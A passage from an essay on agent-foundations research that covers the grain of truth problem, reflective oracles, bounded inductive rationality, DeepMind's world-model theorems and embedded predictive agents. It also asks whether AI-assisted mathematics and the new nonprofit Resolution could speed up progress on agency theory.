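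*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of how easily the condition fails. Two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then always defect". Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best reply has the same form, so the condition holds. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, the best reply falls outside the set and the condition fails. A player who considers every strategy that a computer could follow has the same problem, because finding the best reply usually takes a more powerful reasoner than any in the set.

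Game theorists had secure posts and good journals, yet for two decades they mostly proved impossibility results. John Nachbar, and separately Dean Foster and Peyton Young, found combinations of reasonable-sounding conditions that no set of strategies can meet. Hutter still listed finding a suitable set as an open problem in 2009. MIRI researchers and Paul Christiano introduced the missing tool, the reflective oracle, in 2015. Within about a year Leike, then a doctoral student at the Australian National University, had worked with two of the MIRI researchers to construct a set that contains every computable strategy, as well as best replies to beliefs about the whole set.

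The solution is purely theoretical. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers, with no way to tell how close it is at any point. Players who don't know which game they are in also have to explore. Leike and colleagues had them use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. If all the players do this, they get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

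Nine years later, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, wrote that progress on the problem had been "slow". They also found that the 2016 paper, which had concentrated on unknown games, had not stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. They supplied a correct one and explained why Nachbar's result does not rule it out. That result assumes that every randomising strategy has a predictable counterpart that only makes moves the randomising strategy makes fairly often, but their set of strategies includes one with no such counterpart. In round *t*, this strategy uses the oracle to find out what the *t*-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite, so no predictable program can match its moves indefinitely.

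The 2016 paper had passed review at a leading conference, so the referees missed the gap. Leike and Taylor, who had co-written the paper, helped close it. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for part of the work by Cole Wyeth, who was at the University of Waterloo.

This problem went unsolved for 22 years under academic conditions, until a concept from MIRI, a small nonprofit, made it solvable in about a year. This is hard to reconcile with a simple institutional explanation, and fits MIRI's view that small groups can find concepts an established field misses. But academics also contributed. They posed the problem and proved the theorem that made it interesting, and a doctoral student who had spent years on AIXI helped solve it.

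### Choosing without knowing what would have happened

Logical induction assigns probabilities but doesn't make choices. Garrabrant explained in 2017 that choosing the action with the highest expected reward under those probabilities fails, because the agent would need sensible beliefs about what would follow from actions it isn't going to take.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two options. The first pays 0.5 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent can work out everything that follows from its own code. If it knows that it will choose the first option, the second is worth 1 and it should choose that instead. If it knows that it will choose the second, that option is worth 0 and it should choose the first. So no agent can both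 know what it will choose here and choose the option it knows to be best.

Their solution is to judge an agent by how it learns over an endless series of decisions. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent's own estimates must not, on average, exceed the rewards it gets. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects, the agent has to keep testing it by choosing the option it recommends. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards fall further and further short of the predictions. The agent never needs to know what reward it would have received from an option it didn't choose.

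An auction produces an agent like this. Each hypothesis has a budget that limits how much it can promise. In each round, the highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays what it promised out of its budget and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small regular allowances ensure that the agent never permanently dismisses one without further tests.

The agent learns to take the certain half in almost every round of the awkward offer, and to bet sensibly on digits of π that it can't predict. More generally, if one option always yields at least some easily computed amount, the agent comes to earn at least that much on average. So such an agent, choosing repeatedly between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, would come to take the ten nearly every time. It can't keep rejecting the advice to take the ten, because following that advice always yields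 the promised amount.

This is progress on a central problem in agent foundations, but it changes the question. The program in the original puzzle had one choice and had to reason out an answer before acting. The new agent learns from experience and may choose badly for a very long time before it chooses well. It also considers only the immediate reward of each decision. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory also allows many other outcomes and doesn't predict which will occur.

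Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon, and Demski was at MIRI. They wrote that logical induction had partly inspired their work, and presented it at TARK, the conference that had published logical induction six years earlier. A university therefore helped extend a MIRI result, but with a MIRI researcher on the team. This doesn't show how far Conitzer's group would have got if logical induction had never existed.

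### What a capable agent must know

Researchers at Google DeepMind, a company laboratory, assumed that an agent performs well and asked what it must have learned, instead of trying to define an ideal agent.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret (one that does almost as well as possible) under a large enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. If the agent does as well as possible under all of these changes, the model is exact. For example, an agent can forecast storms from barometer readings without knowing whether storms move barometers or barometers cause storms, as long as nobody interferes. If someone jams the needle, an agent without that knowledge may go on trusting it.

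Richens and Everitt proved this by showing how to extract the model. They vary the mixture of changes and note the points where the agent's best decision switches. From those points they can work out which variables influence which, and how strongly. In an appendix, they tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and a yes-or-no decision.

The theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the world that determine its success. This restriction matters a great deal for embedded agency. A weather forecast meets the condition, but most actions don't. Researchers seem to have lifted the restriction since then. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later result that, according to its title, holds "even under mediation", that is, even when the decision works through its effects on the world.

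In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Suppose, for example, that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. An agent has to pull it 100 times, and chooses at the start whether to aim for the door opening at most *r* times or more than *r* times. A capable agent will choose "more than" if *r* is 10 and "at most" if *r* is 50. It switches somewhere around 30, so its choices reveal that the lever works about 30% of the time, even to someone who can't look inside the agent.

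For an event with true probability *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. With *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. With *n* = 10,001, it is within about 0.7 points. An agent that cares only about the next moment, by contrast, may need no model at all.

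The researchers also tried the method on trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but a simplified version of the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. Altair's critics had asked for theories of agency that someone could check against an actual system. This theory meets that request, though only in a very small world.

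The theorem by Richens and colleagues again treats the agent as outside its world, like Alexei rather than Emmy. It assumes that the world has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. They also point out that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

Richens and colleagues drew a little on work from outside universities. An influential 1970 theorem supposedly shows that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. They object that the "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state, and they cite a 2021 discussion by the independent researcher John Wentworth.

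After that, ideas mostly moved the other way. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) appears to take up the same extension that Santiago Cifuentes worked on at Dovetail. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites both of DeepMind's theorems, along with a paper on world models that Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Altair finished in February 2026. Six months earlier, Altair had written that he had no theory ready to test yet. People outside universities seem to have made faster progress once someone supplied a precise question, though Altair may have been close to a result anyway.

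### Google's embedded agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is the closest a company laboratory has come to taking up MIRI's own problem. Its 13 authors include Hutter and a Google team that studies how AI systems learn alongside one another. They argue that the usual theory fails in that setting because it treats an agent as separate from its world. To predict another agent that is also predicting it, an agent has to predict itself.

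In AIXI, the agent considers possible environments and plans its own actions separately. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes" that include the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. It can therefore change its expectations of others based on what it learns about itself.

Weighting universes by program length favors those that contain copies of the agent. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent's program. A universe that also contains an unrelated program of the same length takes about 2,000 bits to describe. If the other program is an exact copy, the universe takes little more than 1,000 bits, because the program only has to be described once. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the universe with the copy starts out about 2<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as the other. Meulemans and colleagues proved that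 this kind of weighting always links what an agent believes about itself to what it believes about its surroundings, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

Because of this link, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so it cooperates. Standard game theory recommends defection, because neither player's choice causes the other's. Philosophers have argued about this for decades. The new theorems don't settle who is right, but they show that agents that treat their own choices as evidence in this way reach a new kind of equilibrium that takes their similarity into account.

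The team calls reflective oracles a "landmark" construction and takes the idea of embedded agency from Demski and Garrabrant. It used these ideas ten years after MIRI introduced the oracles. The institutional explanation would predict such slow uptake for ideas that circulated mainly among a few specialists, but a large company may also have had no reason to care until it was building agents that interact.

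Like Emmy, the new agents are part of their world and must reason about themselves. But one of their hypotheses correctly describes the whole universe, including themselves, and Emmy is too small to hold such a hypothesis. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without one. Wyeth and colleagues raised another problem with theories based on reflective oracles: it is hard to justify the assumption that all players consult the same oracle.

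### Faster progress or easier questions?

| Work | Setting | What it assumes | What it used from agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | A university and MIRI | A shared, uncomputable oracle | Reflective oracles |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | A university and MIRI | Endless decisions, immediate rewards | Logical induction |
| Richens and Everitt | A company laboratory | Decisions that don't change the relevant parts of the world | Nothing central |
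| Richens and colleagues | A company laboratory | A finite world that the agent sees completely | A criticism of an older theorem |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Mostly a company laboratory | The truth is among the agent's hypotheses | Reflective oracles, embedded agency |

None of this work solved the hardest problems on the 2014 agenda, such as corrigibility. Where it came close, it usually made stronger assumptions or aimed for a weaker result. This is what we would expect if the problems are intrinsically hard. The same pattern appears outside universities and companies, where logical induction also gives its guarantees only in the long run.

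People who choose their own problems tend to choose ones they can solve, which makes it hard to compare groups by their success. Suppose a field has ten problems. Two are tractable, and a good group has a 50% chance of solving each within a decade. The other eight are hard, and the chance for each is 5%. A university group takes the two tractable problems, and an equally good nonprofit takes the eight hard ones. On average, the university solves one problem and the nonprofit solves 0.4. The university's success rate per problem is ten times as high, although the two groups would have done equally well on the same problems.

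University researchers have good reasons to choose this way. A doctoral student needs a finished thesis within a few years, and a referee can check a theorem more easily than a new definition. MIRI chose the problems it thought mattered most for alignment, whether or not anyone knew how to start on them.

MIRI's failures are also easier to see than DeepMind's. MIRI published its list of problems in advance, so anyone can count the ones it left unsolved. DeepMind published no such list, and its researchers may have spent years on theorems about agency that they never proved.

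Even a problem's tractability can depend on earlier work elsewhere. The grain of truth problem looked hopeless until reflective oracles existed. A group that starts on the problem after that will seem much quicker than the people who spent years working without them.

Team size also matters, since Google's 13 authors outnumber MIRI's agent foundations team in a typical year by about three to one. Some of their advantage would disappear if MIRI had been able to hire more people. To isolate the effect of university conditions, somebody would have to assign the same problems at random to similar researchers in different places, which nobody has done. The grain of truth problem is the closest substitute because its statement stayed fixed for decades while the people working on it changed. But it is only one problem, and it attracts attention because somebody solved it.

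### When mathematical labour becomes cheap

Moving to a university changes a researcher's colleagues, incentives and often questions all at once. AI offers a way around part of this difficulty, because a researcher with access to a good model can have far more mathematical work done on the same questions without moving.

That work has recently become much less scarce. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. OpenAI then gave its model Astra a selection of open problems, and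 Astra solved ten.

If agent foundations progressed slowly because it had too few skilled mathematicians, AI should now be able to quickly settle the field's well-posed problems, meaning those with a definite answer that a proof could establish. For example, Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether their agents' behaviour in games converges to the standard equilibria, and conjecture that someone could build such agents from logical inductors by adding randomness. Wyeth and colleagues ask which probability distributions a program can produce regardless of which reflective oracle it consults.

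If the difficulty was in posing the problems, AI could answer all of these and leave the field's main questions largely unchanged. Nobody can ask a model to prove the right theorem about corrigibility until someone has defined corrigibility. The same is true of goals with limited scope, and of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

Observers of AI mathematics have noticed the same division of labour. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, published in thezvi, says the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question and leaving the model to work on it. Similarly, the mathematician Lauren Williams said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, a perfectly clear question but probably not an interesting one. In June,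 the newspaper listed finding fruitful questions among the tasks AI had not yet mastered.

Proving results and posing questions overlap, however. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that AI systems sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with very little human help. Quick proofs can also help people find definitions. With a capable model, someone working on logical induction could have proposed a definition in the morning, learned by evening which of the desired properties it implied, and tried another the next day. If definitions now start to appear much faster, a shortage of mathematical labour was probably slowing the search for them as well.

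If researchers failed to find good definitions, the cause could still be either institutions or the subject itself. People who can recognise a good question may be rare because the field trained so few of them, or because agency has no neat definition to find.

### The first AI-assisted work on agency

There is little evidence so far. As of early December 2026, no AI-written solution to any of the 2014 problems seems to have appeared. This is weak evidence that the problems are badly posed, because AI companies have mostly tried their models on famous problems, and few people outside the field have heard of tiling agents. The models are also more useful for some kinds of mathematics than others. Pixton, a mathematician who describes using them for research in *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), expects their usefulness to vary greatly between people and problems.

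One early example is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), by a MATS trainee whose mentor was Richard Ngo. The paper treats a person at different times as several players in a game, and introduces new kinds of equilibrium to describe how someone can get stuck in a bad arrangement with their future selves. The trainee developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance". Such work would once have needed a stronger mathematical background or more help from a mentor. But the field already has many concepts, so the paper's value depends on whether its new ones are good, which a correct proof can't show.

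A much larger attempt began in June 2026, when Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and several colleagues launched a nonprofit called Resolution. It aims to automate as much alignment research as it can, using theory and experiments as separate checks on the results. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. The founders plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them working together in Berkeley, and list agent foundations among their interests.

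A lack of money is unlikely to hold Resolution back for now. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is unconditional, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The unconditional part alone is nearly twice the roughly $58 million that MIRI spent from 2013 to 2025. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

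The founders don't expect money and machines to be enough. In their launch announcement, they suggested that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions", and said AI models did not yet have this kind of judgement to the same degree as the best human researchers. They expected their early work to look more like ordinary programming with an AI assistant, where people and machines take turns, than like the Erdős results, where the problems were well defined from the start. They also worried that mistakes would be hard to catch wherever the work relied on judgement. They therefore plan to gather experienced researchers, give them many chances to use their judgement, and record what they do so that models can learn from it.

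Resolution will change nearly every condition in dispute. Its researchers will have good salaries, plenty of colleagues and powerful models, and will publish openly by default after checking for dangerous uses. The main exception is mentorship, since Resolution doesn't currently plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring. If it makes rapid progress on agency, researchers will find it difficult to tell which of these changes was responsible. Resolution may also pick easier questions, because its founders hope to apply some of the field's ideas to existing language models, a more modest aim than a general theory of agents.

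A smaller experiment would be easier to interpret. Researchers could give the same models the open questions that Oesterheld, Wyeth and their colleagues have published, and questions of similar age and precision from ordinary game theory, then count how many of each the models solve.
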